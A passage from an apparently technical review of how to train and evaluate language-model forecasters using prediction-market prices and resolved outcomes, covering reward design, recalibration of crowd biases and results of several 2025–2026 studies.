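The model therefore learns as if its target were t, a mixture of the outcome and the crowd forecast with a weight of κ/(1 + κ) on the crowd. Because the penalty is equivalent to a mixed target, it should also weaken as more similar questions resolve. If the true probability is 30% and the crowd forecast is 40%, the best κ is 21 for one question, 1 for 21 similar questions and 0.1 for 210.

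The effect of the KL divergence depends on its direction, which Lee and colleagues don't specify. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.1% and the model's is 30%. Weighting the differences by the crowd's probabilities gives a divergence of 0.35, and combining this version with the log score again gives an ordinary mixed target. Weighting them by the model's probabilities gives a divergence of 1.46, which grows without limit as the crowd's forecast approaches zero. The second version heavily penalizes disagreement with a nearly certain crowd, even when the crowd is wrong.

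A weak penalty does not fix the flaw in GRPO that Bereket and Leskovec found. In the earlier example, where the model gave answers of 70% and 90% and the correct probability was 70%, κ must exceed 2 before training favors the 70% answer, even if the crowd forecast is also 70%.

Lee and colleagues also suggest a smaller penalty for markets with few participants, whose prices may be noisier. Earlier, Halawi and colleagues removed questions with little trading or few forecasts from their dataset altogether. But noise alone justifies only a small reduction in the crowd's weight. In the example with 21 similar questions, even independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points lowers the best weight on the crowd only from 0.50 to 0.46.

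An error that thin markets share matters much more. If it doubles from 10 points to 20, the best weight falls to 0.20. Trading volume does not measure this error, and a busy market can have one too, so a trainer should compare thin and busy markets on resolved questions before choosing the weights. Dividing each question's reward by 1 + κ also helps, because otherwise questions with busy markets get more influence over the model as well as a stronger pull toward the crowd.

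A practical advantage of the penalty is that a single training run can include questions with and without markets. When a question has no market, the trainer can set κ to zero and use the outcome alone. Lee and colleagues proposed the penalty but did not test it.

### Crowd labels first, outcomes second

A trainer can also use the two labels one after the other. The model first learns to match crowd forecasts, then continues training on outcomes.

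A simple model of learning shows why the order could work well. Suppose the first stage leaves the forecast for a group of similar questions at the crowd's value c. Each outcome then moves the forecast part of the way toward 0% or 100%. If the first outcome moves it by 1/(m + 1) of the distance, the second by 1/(m + 2) and so on, the forecast after n outcomes is

(mc + nō)/(m + n),

where ō is the share of questions that resolved Yes. The crowd counts for as much as m outcomes, and its influence shrinks automatically as more questions resolve. Setting m to p(1 − p)/b², where b is the crowd's error, gives exactly the best mixture for every n. With a true probability of 30% and a crowd at 40%, m is 21.

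Keeping the steps the same size works less well in the long run, as this example shows.

| Outcomes in the second stage | Expected squared error, shrinking steps | Expected squared error, constant steps of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0097 |
| 21 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| 210 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |

With a constant step size, training on outcomes eventually removes the crowd's error from the model, but each new outcome keeps moving the forecast by the same amount. Training on outcomes first and crowd forecasts second would be worse, because a long final stage on crowd forecasts would bring the crowd's error back.

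The calculation is only a guide, because a language model does not store a separate forecast for each group of questions. Training on outcomes for one topic may change forecasts on others, including topics where the crowd was right and few questions have resolved. The first stage can also produce a model that always gives the crowd's number. Group-relative methods such as GRPO cannot improve that model, because they learn nothing when all the answers sampled for a question are the same.

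No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence. Xu and colleagues list several systems that follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but none that goes from crowd labels to outcomes. The closest test is in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used another AI model's forecasts for the first stage. xAI's Grok-3-Mini wrote forecasts with reasoning for 10,000 questions based on articles in *The Guardian*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these forecasts, then trained it with GRPO using their usual reward. Adding the first stage gave higher accuracy and much better calibration, but a slightly worse Brier score. This suggests that another model's forecasts can be a useful starting point, but it does not show how a crowd's forecasts would compare or whether the second stage would correct the crowd's errors.

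### Rewarding the model for beating the crowd

If the goal is to beat the crowd, it seems natural to reward the model for its score minus the crowd's score. In group-relative training, this makes no difference at all. The crowd's score on a question is the same number, k, for every answer in the group. Subtracting k from each reward also lowers the group's average by k, so

(rᵢ − k) − (average reward − k) = rᵢ − average reward,

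where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. The standard deviation does not change either. In the earlier example with answers of 70% and 90%, subtracting the score of a crowd at 60% turns the rewards after a Yes from −0.09 and −0.01 into 0.07 and 0.15, and the gap between them stays the same.

This applies to the training run in *Future-as-Label* (2026). The model, Qwen3-32B, made four forecasts for each event. Once the event resolved, the researchers gave each forecast a log score and subtracted the average of the four scores from it. Subtracting the crowd's score as well would not have changed the training.

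Subtracting the crowd's score from the model's can help in reinforcement learning methods that do not compare answers within a group. It removes some of the luck in the reward without changing which forecast is best on average. If the model forecasts 35%, and the crowd's forecast and the true probability are both 30%, the subtraction cuts the variance of the reward by a factor of nine. This speeds up learning but does not teach the model where the crowd is wrong.

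The crowd's score does affect what the model learns if the reward depends on passing a threshold, such as 1 for beating the crowd and 0 otherwise. If the crowd's forecast and the true probability are both 30%, every forecast below 30% beats the crowd 70% of the time, so a forecast of 0% earns as much on average as 29%. If the crowd's forecast is 20% and the true probability is 30%, any forecast below 20% beats the crowd 70% of the time, while a forecast of 30% does so only 30% of the time. This reward trains the model to move its forecast away from the true probability, as the filter used by Halawi and colleagues can.

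Requiring the model to beat the crowd by a minimum margin does not solve this. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that even a good forecaster can beat a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in average Brier score. Luck has a much larger effect on the score for a single question. If the crowd is at 30% and the trainer requires a margin of 0.02, the model must answer below about 26.5% or above about 31.4% to have a chance of a reward, so a model that correctly agrees with the crowd never earns one.

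Clipping, which limits how large a gain or loss can be, causes a similar problem. Suppose the reward is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, clipped to between −0.1 and 0.1, and the crowd correctly forecasts 30%. If the model forecasts 0%, it gains 0.09 when the event does not happen. When the event does happen, the model should lose 0.51, but clipping reduces the loss to 0.1. The average reward is 0.033, compared with zero for copying the crowd, so the model does best by answering 0%.

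With log scores, it also matters what the trainer limits. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) measures a forecaster's advantage over the market as

ln max(f*, 0.001) − ln max(c*, 0.001),

where f* and c* are the probabilities that the forecaster and the market gave to what actually happened. The limit prevents infinite penalties. As a measure of performance it does little harm, but as a reward it would slightly favor false certainty. For an event with a true probability of 0.2%, the forecaster's part of the formula averages −0.0138 for an answer of 0% and −0.0144 for an honest answer. *Future-as-Label* avoids this by limiting the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

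Finally, a trainer can use the crowd to decide how much each question counts. This is safe if the weight is fixed before the outcome is known, for example if questions with a crowd forecast near 50% count double. A weight that depends on the outcome changes what the model learns. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, evaluate forecasts of company takeovers with a score that emphasizes cases where the market was surprised. A success counts in proportion to 1 − c and a failure in proportion to c, before some further adjustments. If a trainer used these basic weights in a loss, the best forecast would satisfy

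log-odds of f = log-odds of p − log-odds of c.

When the crowd is right, the two terms cancel and the model answers 50%. The model would learn the crowd's error instead of the event's probability, and its forecasts would make sense only with the crowd's log-odds added back. The standard deviation in GRPO is also a weight that depends on the outcome, so dividing by it distorts forecasts.

### Experiments that add the crowd to outcomes

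Two experiments have trained models on the same questions with and without crowd labels. Jajal and colleagues used corporate takeovers. Investors profit from predicting whether an announced deal will close, so the target company's share price gives a crowd forecast. For example, if the buyer has offered $50 a share and the price would fall to $30 without a deal, a price of $48 implies a 90% chance of success, since (48 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.9.

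The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on reports about each deal, using a mixture of the market's estimate and the outcome as the target. The market's weight was 0.3 when the companies announced the deal and fell to zero as the deal approached resolution. They took the market's estimate from seven days after the forecast date, since trading just after an announcement is often noisy.

If that estimate gives a new deal a 10% chance of failure, the target is 3% when the deal closes and 73% when it fails. If the market is right, these targets average 10%. Unlike the filter, a mixed target does not push forecasts toward 0% or 100% when the crowd is correct.

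The researchers trained the model on 1,244 deals and tested it on 404 later ones. They used a Brier score that gave successful and unsuccessful deals equal total weight, although most deals succeed. They split the score into one part for poor calibration and another for poor discrimination.

| Version | Balanced Brier score | Calibration part | Discrimination part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
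| The same, recalibrated afterward | 0.186 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Fine-tuned on outcomes alone | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| Fine-tuned on outcomes and market | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |

Lower is better in every column. Adding the market improved the score considerably, but only through better calibration, and discrimination became slightly worse. The market may have helped mainly by moving targets away from 0% and 100%, which made the model overconfident. A target that moved every outcome the same distance toward the average success rate might have worked just as well. Jajal and colleagues did not test such a target, so the experiment does not show that the model learned anything from the market about particular deals. Some of the documents the model read mentioned share prices, so the market may also have influenced its answers directly.

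The other experiment used general forecasting questions and found a much smaller benefit. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to correct the forecasts of larger models. It takes the question and the larger model's forecast and outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, whose mean is the corrected forecast. The training loss is the sum of the mean's negative log score against the outcome and the KL divergence between the distribution and a histogram of crowd forecasts. Unlike a single crowd forecast, the histogram shows how much forecasters disagreed.

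Dai and colleagues trained models on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested them on 1,614 later ones. The Brier scores for four of the larger models were as follows.

| Source of the original forecast | Original | Corrected, outcomes alone | Corrected, outcomes and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
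| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.185 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

Outcomes account for most of the improvement. Crowd labels added between 0.001 and 0.003, about as much as scores varied between training runs. They helped in all four comparisons, but the comparisons share the same test questions and are not independent. Crowd labels improved discrimination in every case, while calibration improved for two models and worsened slightly for the other two. This differs from the pattern Jajal and colleagues found.

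One reason for the small gain may be that the correcting model was given no news. A crowd forecast of 80% can reflect a report published that morning, and a model without that report cannot learn why the forecast is high. The crowd labels were also less distinct from outcomes than they seem. Polymarket does not publish individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues built the Polymarket histograms from prices between a market's opening and its close, and late prices are often close to the outcome.

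Neither experiment included a model trained on crowd forecasts alone. Levy trained models on each label separately but used different questions for each. No published experiment appears to have compared crowd labels, outcomes and both on the same questions. The comparison with a crowd-only model matters most for beating the crowd, because it would show how much outcomes improve a model that has already learned to imitate the crowd. The existing results suggest only that crowd labels can improve a model trained on outcomes.

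## Can a model learn where crowds err?

Trainers can also use resolved questions to correct the crowd's forecasts directly, without training a language model at all. The simplest correction is recalibration on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(crowd).

The number a shifts every forecast toward Yes or No, while b spreads forecasts away from 50% or pulls them closer to it. If a is near zero, b above 1 means the crowd has been underconfident, and b below 1 means it has been overconfident. The trainer chooses the pair that gives the adjusted crowd forecasts the best log score on resolved questions. Statisticians call this logistic recalibration or Platt scaling.

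Suppose a = 0 and b = 1.3. A crowd forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, and multiplying by 1.3 gives 1.10, or 75%. If 75% is the true probability, the expected Brier score improves by (0.75 − 0.70)² = 0.0025. The largest gain with this slope is only about 0.0034, for crowd forecasts near 80% or 20%.

Gains this small are hard to confirm. The corrected forecast of 75% scores 0.0275 better than 70% when the event happens and 0.0725 worse when it does not. The average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,200 independent questions.

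### Longshots, favorites and timid prices

The best-known error in betting markets is the favorite-longshot bias. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, so prices are too close to 50% and b is above 1. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades (*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 2026). For each purchase in a resolved market, they calculated what the buyer would have earned by holding the contract until the market resolved. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and contracts bought for 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar.

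The loss on longshots is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted all contracts equally instead of all dollars, the loss was 6.3% and statistically significant. That is a poor return for a bettor, but it implies only a tiny error in probability. If 5-cent contracts lose 6.3% on average, they win 4.7% of the time, and forecasting 4.7% instead of 5% improves the expected Brier score by 0.00001.

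The sign of the bias can even depend on how the contracts are weighted. Polymarket lists a separate contract for each candidate in an election and groups them as one event. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled the purchases within each event and gave every event equal weight, longshots gained 4.1%. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, and they dominated the average across contracts. Anyone fitting a correction should therefore weight questions the same way they will be weighted when the model is tested. The bias also varied by topic, appearing in markets on politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports.

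*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimated a and b for different kinds of markets on Polymarket and on Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US government. The estimates leave out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents. These are the values of b on Kalshi for four of the nine time ranges.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours left | 2–7 days left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
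| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Prices are usually too close to 50 cents when resolution is far off. Political prices have this bias at almost every time horizon, and the average slope for politics on Polymarket is also high, at 1.45. If a is close to zero, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out, while a weather contract at the same price in the last hour has only about a 64% chance.

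Trade size matters too, at least for politics on Kalshi. The slope there was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices of the largest trades needed the biggest correction away from 50%. There was no such difference in sports. On Polymarket the difference in politics was smaller, and it was no longer statistically clear once Le allowed for many trades coming from the same market.

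To see how much recalibration could gain, one can split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calculating miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty starts with grouping questions that have similar forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its questions that resolved Yes. Discrimination measures how far those shares are from the overall share of Yes, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share. Perfect recalibration would remove miscalibration and leave the other two unchanged.

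In Le's Kalshi data, miscalibration accounted for 0.024 of the 0.119 Brier score in politics, or a fifth. In the other five subjects it was 0.001 or less. Those figures combine all time ranges, so opposite errors can partly cancel, as they probably do for weather. They also give large trades more weight, which makes politics look worse than it would if every trade counted equally.

*Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) tracks the weather error hour by hour in markets on the daily high temperature in ten cities, where each contract covers a narrow range. Six hours before the warmest part of the day, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots were slightly overpriced a day or two ahead, by about 0.9 points at 48 hours. Traders became too confident once the answer seemed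 almost settled, which agrees with the low slopes on Kalshi.

Although the error was large, correcting it barely helped. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to markets from December to May and tested it on 310 city-days in July. The average log score moved from −1.4450 to −1.4445, and none of their three measures showed a statistically significant improvement. Most prices were already about right, and few contracts were in the range where the error was large. The curve also used only the price, although the error depended on the hours remaining too.

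### Why pooled forecasts call for extremizing

The main justification for extremizing (recalibration with a = 0 and b above 1) is that people often hold different pieces of evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, explain this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is, before any flips, equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Two forecasters each see a different flip, and both flips land heads. Each forecaster should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, so their average is also 2/3, but someone who saw both flips should forecast 3/4.

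The gap widens with more forecasters. If ten people each saw a different flip land heads, their average forecast would still be 2/3, but their combined evidence would justify 11/12. If all ten had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be correct. Someone who sees only the ten forecasts cannot tell these cases apart.

Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a rule that works reasonably well in both. Their rule moves the average away from the prior, which is the forecast one would make before hearing from anyone:

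new forecast = prior + d × (average − prior).

If everyone has the same information, d should be 1, and if their information is fully independent, d can be as high as the number of forecasters. Neyman and Roughgarden assumed that each additional forecaster's information adds less than the one before, and chose the d that gives the best guarantee under that assumption. It is 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number grows. For two forecasters, plain averaging guarantees 71% of the improvement that someone with all the information could make over the prior, and using their d raises the guarantee to 76%.

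*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that applies Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of √3 to log-odds. This moves forecasts away from 50%, whatever the prior is. Suppose an event of this kind usually happens 20% of the time and the average forecast is 30%. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule raises the forecast to 37%, because the forecasters have found reasons to go above 20%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers it to 19%. The theorem therefore does not justify setting b to √3, although that value may still work well in practice.

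The multiplier did work well for Alur and colleagues, whose system averages ten forecasts from a language model. It improved the average's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the multiplier probably corrected for that as well as for the effect of averaging. The pooled forecasts of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, were also too close to 50% on ForecastBench questions. The best multiplier for them was 1.72, but the researchers found that value after seeing the outcomes.

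The case for extremizing is weaker when forecasters share information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives good reason to extremize only slightly. It proves, in a model where forecasters' information partly overlaps, that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm, though it can do either. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the right amount of extremizing shrinks as forecasters share more of their evidence, and in some cases the average should move inward instead. Traders on a market share a good deal of information because they can see the current price and respond to it. A high slope in a market may therefore have other causes, such as strong and opposing political beliefs among traders, one of the explanations Le considers.

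### A clear bias that was hard to correct

In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (October 2026) found a systematic crowd error that recalibration could hardly fix. They examined 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the questions resolved Yes. Markets that other users created about outside events were off by only 0.9 points. The bias was larger when the outcome was in doubt. Personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80% resolved Yes 9.4 points less often than the prices implied.

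The bias came from the crowd rather than from the people setting the goals. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, other traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, toward how often such events happen. They lowered the prices of personal goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of those goals succeeded. Goals were also overpriced in markets where the person who set the goal never traded. Chen and colleagues found no clear overpricing when the question named something the person would not want, such as falling ill.

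They fitted a and b on markets that had resolved before 2025, with separate values for personal markets, and tested the correction on 1,297 later markets. It improved the Brier score by about 1.5%, from 0.141 to 0.139. The 95% interval for the change ran from an improvement of 0.0058 to a worsening of 0.0022, so the correction may not have helped. The three parts of the Brier score, calculated over all the markets, explain why the gain was so small.

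| | Personal markets | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Uncertainty | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |

Personal markets scored 0.056 worse than markets on outside events. Of that gap, 0.049 came from weaker discrimination, meaning that traders could not tell well enough which people would succeed. Perfect recalibration would have removed only the 0.004 due to miscalibration.

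Final prices are also a demanding test because they can already reflect news of the result. When Chen and colleagues used prices from one day after a market opened, a single correction for all markets improved the score on personal markets from 0.230 to 0.224, a gain of 2.5% that was small but statistically clear. Recalibration is therefore likely to be somewhat more useful for forecasts made well before the outcome than the test on final prices suggests.

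### Calibration and discrimination need different information

A trainer can fix calibration using only past forecasts and outcomes, but fixing discrimination requires information that the crowd did not use. Suppose the crowd gives 60% to many questions, half with a true probability of 90% and half with a true probability of 30%. About 60% of them will resolve Yes, so the crowd is perfectly calibrated. Yet each forecast is 30 points off, which adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score. A formula whose only input is the crowd forecast will give all these questions the same probability, however many outcomes the trainer collects.

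The subject of a question is an intermediate case. In Le's data, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of 89% in politics and 69% in weather. A correction that uses the subject will assign different probabilities to a political question and a weather question at the same price, so it improves discrimination as well as calibration. The traders knew the subject of each market but did not fully allow for it. A language model that reads the question could learn finer distinctions if enough similar questions have resolved.

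However, information that traders can easily see may already be in the price. When Chen and colleagues added the number of traders and whether the person had traded to their correction for personal markets, the improvement on later markets fell slightly, from 0.0021 to 0.0016. Adding the person's record on earlier goals did not help either. Much of the missing information seems to have been private. The person's own orders accounted for 38% of the total price movement toward the outcome, with nearly half of that 38% coming on the last day. The creators of markets on outside events accounted for only 9%. A model that reads the news would have no better access to someone's progress on a thesis than the other traders had.

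### Can past trades reveal the error?

A model might also learn from the market's own history. A price that jumped an hour ago on one large order may deserve less trust than one that has been steady for weeks. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of machine learning model that predict a Polymarket outcome from earlier trades, and compared them with a forecaster that repeats the latest price. The models' inputs included prices, volumes, volatility and the time remaining.

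| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest price | 0.162 | −0.474 | 0.804 |
| Small neural network | 0.173 | −0.523 | 0.827 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.176 | −0.522 | 0.764 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a question that resolved Yes received a higher forecast than one that resolved No. The neural network did slightly better than the latest price on this measure, but its probabilities were less accurate. No model beat the price on the Brier score or the log score, and two had a worse Brier score than always forecasting 50%.

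The experiment was far too small to settle the question. Jia and colleagues trained the models on 84 markets and tested them on 18. Each market appeared at three stages, which gave 54 test examples but still only 18 outcomes. The 95% interval for the neural network's Brier score (0.134 to 0.213) fell entirely within the interval for the latest price's (0.099 to 0.231). Two of the stages were also defined as fractions of the market's total trading, which nobody can know while the market is open. Finally, the models had to learn from those 84 markets that the latest price is a good forecast. Starting from the price and learning only an adjustment would have been easier.

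Jia and colleagues did try an adjustment in a larger study of professional basketball games. Market prices before the games were already well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.203 on 1,136 test markets, and a flexible recalibration curve improved them little. A second model used recent price movements, trading volume and the activity of individual accounts to adjust the price six hours before each game, but it did not make the probabilities more accurate. Errors are hard to find in basketball markets because statistics and injury reports are public. Le also found that sports prices were close to calibrated shortly before the event. The same method might find more errors in political markets.

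### Small categories

Crowd errors differ between subjects, but fitting a separate correction for each kind of question leaves few outcomes to estimate each correction from. Suppose a category contains 50 resolved questions with crowd forecasts of 70% or 30%, and the crowd is perfectly calibrated. The fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.36, so slopes of 0.65 and 1.35 will be common even though the correct slope is 1.

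Some of Le's narrower political categories have extreme slopes. Among markets with one to three hours left, those about the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14. With a = 0, that slope would turn a price of 70 cents into a forecast of 47%, and a price of 30 cents into 53%. Le attributes the negative slope to a few neglected markets during the change of administration. Markets on elections for governor had a slope of 4.02 in one time range, which would turn 70 cents into 97%, again with a = 0.

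Thousands of trades can depend on one outcome, so a large number of trades does not solve the problem. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors became about 50 times larger than they would be for independent trades. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi provide roughly as much evidence as 2,000 independent ones. Le divided the Kalshi data into 216 groups by subject, time remaining and trade size, and concluded that about half of the variation in their slopes was noise.

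The usual remedy is partial pooling, which moves each category's slope toward the overall average:

slope used = overall slope + w × (category's fitted slope − overall slope), where w = V / (V + s²).

Here V is the variance of the true slopes across categories and s² is the variance that noise adds to a fitted slope. If half of the observed variation is noise, w is 0.5. Suppose the overall slope is 1.1 and a category has a fitted slope of 1.8. Partial pooling then gives a slope of 1.45, which turns a price of 70 cents into a forecast of 77%, compared with 82% from the fitted slope. If the category is no different from the rest, the true probability is 72%. Compared with forecasting 72%, using the fitted slope adds 0.011 to the expected Brier score, partial pooling adds 0.003, and leaving the price unchanged adds 0.0003.

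A correction can also fail on a new set of questions. Alur and colleagues fitted several corrections for their language model's forecasts using Halawi and colleagues' older dataset, then tested them on the ForecastBench questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3, with no fitting | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | 0.1071 |
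| Platt scaling, fitted on the older dataset | 0.1104 |
| Flexible curve, fitted on the older dataset | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling lost almost half of its benefit when it was fitted to the older dataset, and the flexible curve lost most of its benefit. Le had similar trouble with market prices, where the pattern of slopes predicted a missing group fairly well from the other groups but did poorly when an entire subject was missing. A trainer with no resolved questions on a subject may do better with a mild general correction, or none, than with one borrowed from elsewhere.

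### Biases that fade

A market's errors are also opportunities for profit. If a political contract that costs 70 cents has an 83% chance of paying out within a week, a buyer can expect to earn about 15% after Kalshi's fee of 1.5 cents. Such a return should attract traders, whose purchases would raise the price until the bias disappeared. Le leaves open whether the measured slopes are stable over time. The slopes may already have shrunk, or they may partly reflect a few elections in which the favorites happened to win.

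An outdated correction hurts accuracy about as much as it originally helped. In the first example, the crowd said 70% when the true probability was 75%, and a slope of 1.3 gained 0.0025. If traders later move the price to 75%, the same correction raises the forecast to 81% and loses 0.0032. The trainer may not notice for a long time, because detecting a change of this size takes more than a thousand questions.

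Evidence on whether such biases last is mixed. Jia and colleagues turned their basketball adjustment into a trading strategy, which made a profit on the games they used to choose the model, although the interval for the return included zero. The strategy lost money in 2026, so the apparent opportunity may have disappeared or never existed. In the weather markets, late favorites were still overpriced in July. Buying No on contracts that cost 75 to 95 cents in the last 12 hours would have returned 51% after fees, with an interval from 2% to 103%, if traders could have bought at the average price. On Manifold, personal markets were overpriced by 3.1 points more than markets on outside events in 2021–2023 and by 4.2 points more in 2024–2026. Manifold uses play money, so its traders have less reason to correct the error.

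Because a crowd's biases may fade, trainers can give recent questions more weight when fitting a correction. Each estimate then relies on fewer outcomes, which makes overfitting more likely, so a correction that must keep up with a changing market can have only a few parameters.

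## What happens when the model is given the crowd forecast as an input?

Unlike a recalibration formula, a language model can read the news, so it can treat two questions with the same crowd forecast differently. One way to use this ability is to start from the crowd forecast and let the model revise it:

log-odds(answer) = log-odds(crowd) + correction(evidence).

If the model has found nothing new, it can match the crowd forecast exactly by setting its correction to zero, whereas a model that forecasts from scratch must first work out everything the crowd already knows.

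Suppose the crowd says 40%, which is −0.41 in log-odds, and the model finds a court filing that is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule the correction is ln 2, or 0.69, which raises the log-odds to 0.29, or 57%. This is right only if the crowd hasn't seen the filing. If traders have already read it, the 40% already reflects it, and adding 0.69 counts the same evidence twice. The correction should cover only what the crowd missed or misjudged, and the model can't work that out from the filing alone.

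Training on resolved outcomes can teach the model to correct the crowd forecast it is given. If the trainer uses the log score, each resolved question changes the correction, which is added to the crowd's log-odds, in proportion to the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) minus the model's forecast. Suppose the crowd gives 40% to many questions that involve a particular kind of filing. If 40% of them resolve Yes, the changes cancel and the correction stays at zero. If half resolve Yes, the correction settles at about 0.41, which raises the forecast from 40% to 50%.

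Most published tests of the idea prompt a model instead of training one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used a method close to the formula above. After each web search, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were Yes, and separately if it were No. To calculate the correction, the method added 0.5 to each rating, took the logarithm of the ratio of Yes to No, and multiplied it by a constant below 1 to limit double counting. With a rating of 8 for Yes, 5 for No, and a constant of 0.35, a single search moves a forecast of 40% to 44%.

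On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting forecasts. But a model that read the same evidence and stated a new probability after each search scored 0.088. In one version of the rating method, the best constant was zero, so the ratings did not improve the forecasts. Murphy chose the constants on the same 80 questions and started questions without a market at 50%, so the gain over the starting forecasts does not show how much the method improves on a market price.

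### Market-Conditioned Prompting

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave the model the market price and asked it to judge whether the market was right, a method called Market-Conditioned Prompting (MCP). The questions came from Kalshi markets on what executives will say in earnings calls, the conference calls in which companies discuss their results. A contract resolves Yes if its keyword appears in the transcript. For example, a week before one Apple call, the market gave "M3" a 47% chance and "Streaming" 36%. Of the two, only "Streaming" came up.

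Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the market price, the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items, all from at least a week before the call being forecast. They described the price to the model as the collective expectation of traders and asked it to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair, then to give its own probability. They also advised it to lean toward the price when uncertain. They did not train any weights, and they tested the model on 856 markets covering 70 calls between April and December 2025.

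| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the keyword and company only | 0.264 |
| With transcript and news | 0.199 |
| With transcript, news and price, but no advice on using the price | 0.167 |
| MCP | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |

MCP was much better than ordinary prompting and slightly better calibrated than the market, but it was less accurate than the market price included in the prompt. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement from 0.167 to 0.147 to the model's reasoning about the price, but the model may also have just stayed closer to the price, as the prompt advised. Repeating the price every time would have scored 0.140, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model found any of the market's errors.

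MCP may have found some information that the price lacked. An average with 70% of the weight on the price and 30% on MCP scored 0.139, a little better than the price alone. The three scores together imply that MCP's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 12 percentage points, and that these revisions were in the right direction on average but almost four times too large. Training on outcomes could correct their size. However, the average beat the price by only 0.001 on 70 calls, which may easily be luck.

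The market and MCP fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases, and the market was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. Kim and colleagues point out that MCP did better when the price was between 50% and 70%, where it was closer in 22 of 38 such cases, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

### Results on ForecastBench

In the original version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), only some models received the crowd forecast on market questions. The language model with the best overall score, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was one of them. Alur and colleagues put its score on 76 market questions at 0.109 (the table in *ForecastBench* has 0.107), where lower is better. The market price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating the price it was given. Alur and colleagues' own system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.075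 when it received the price.

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price | Price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no search | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |

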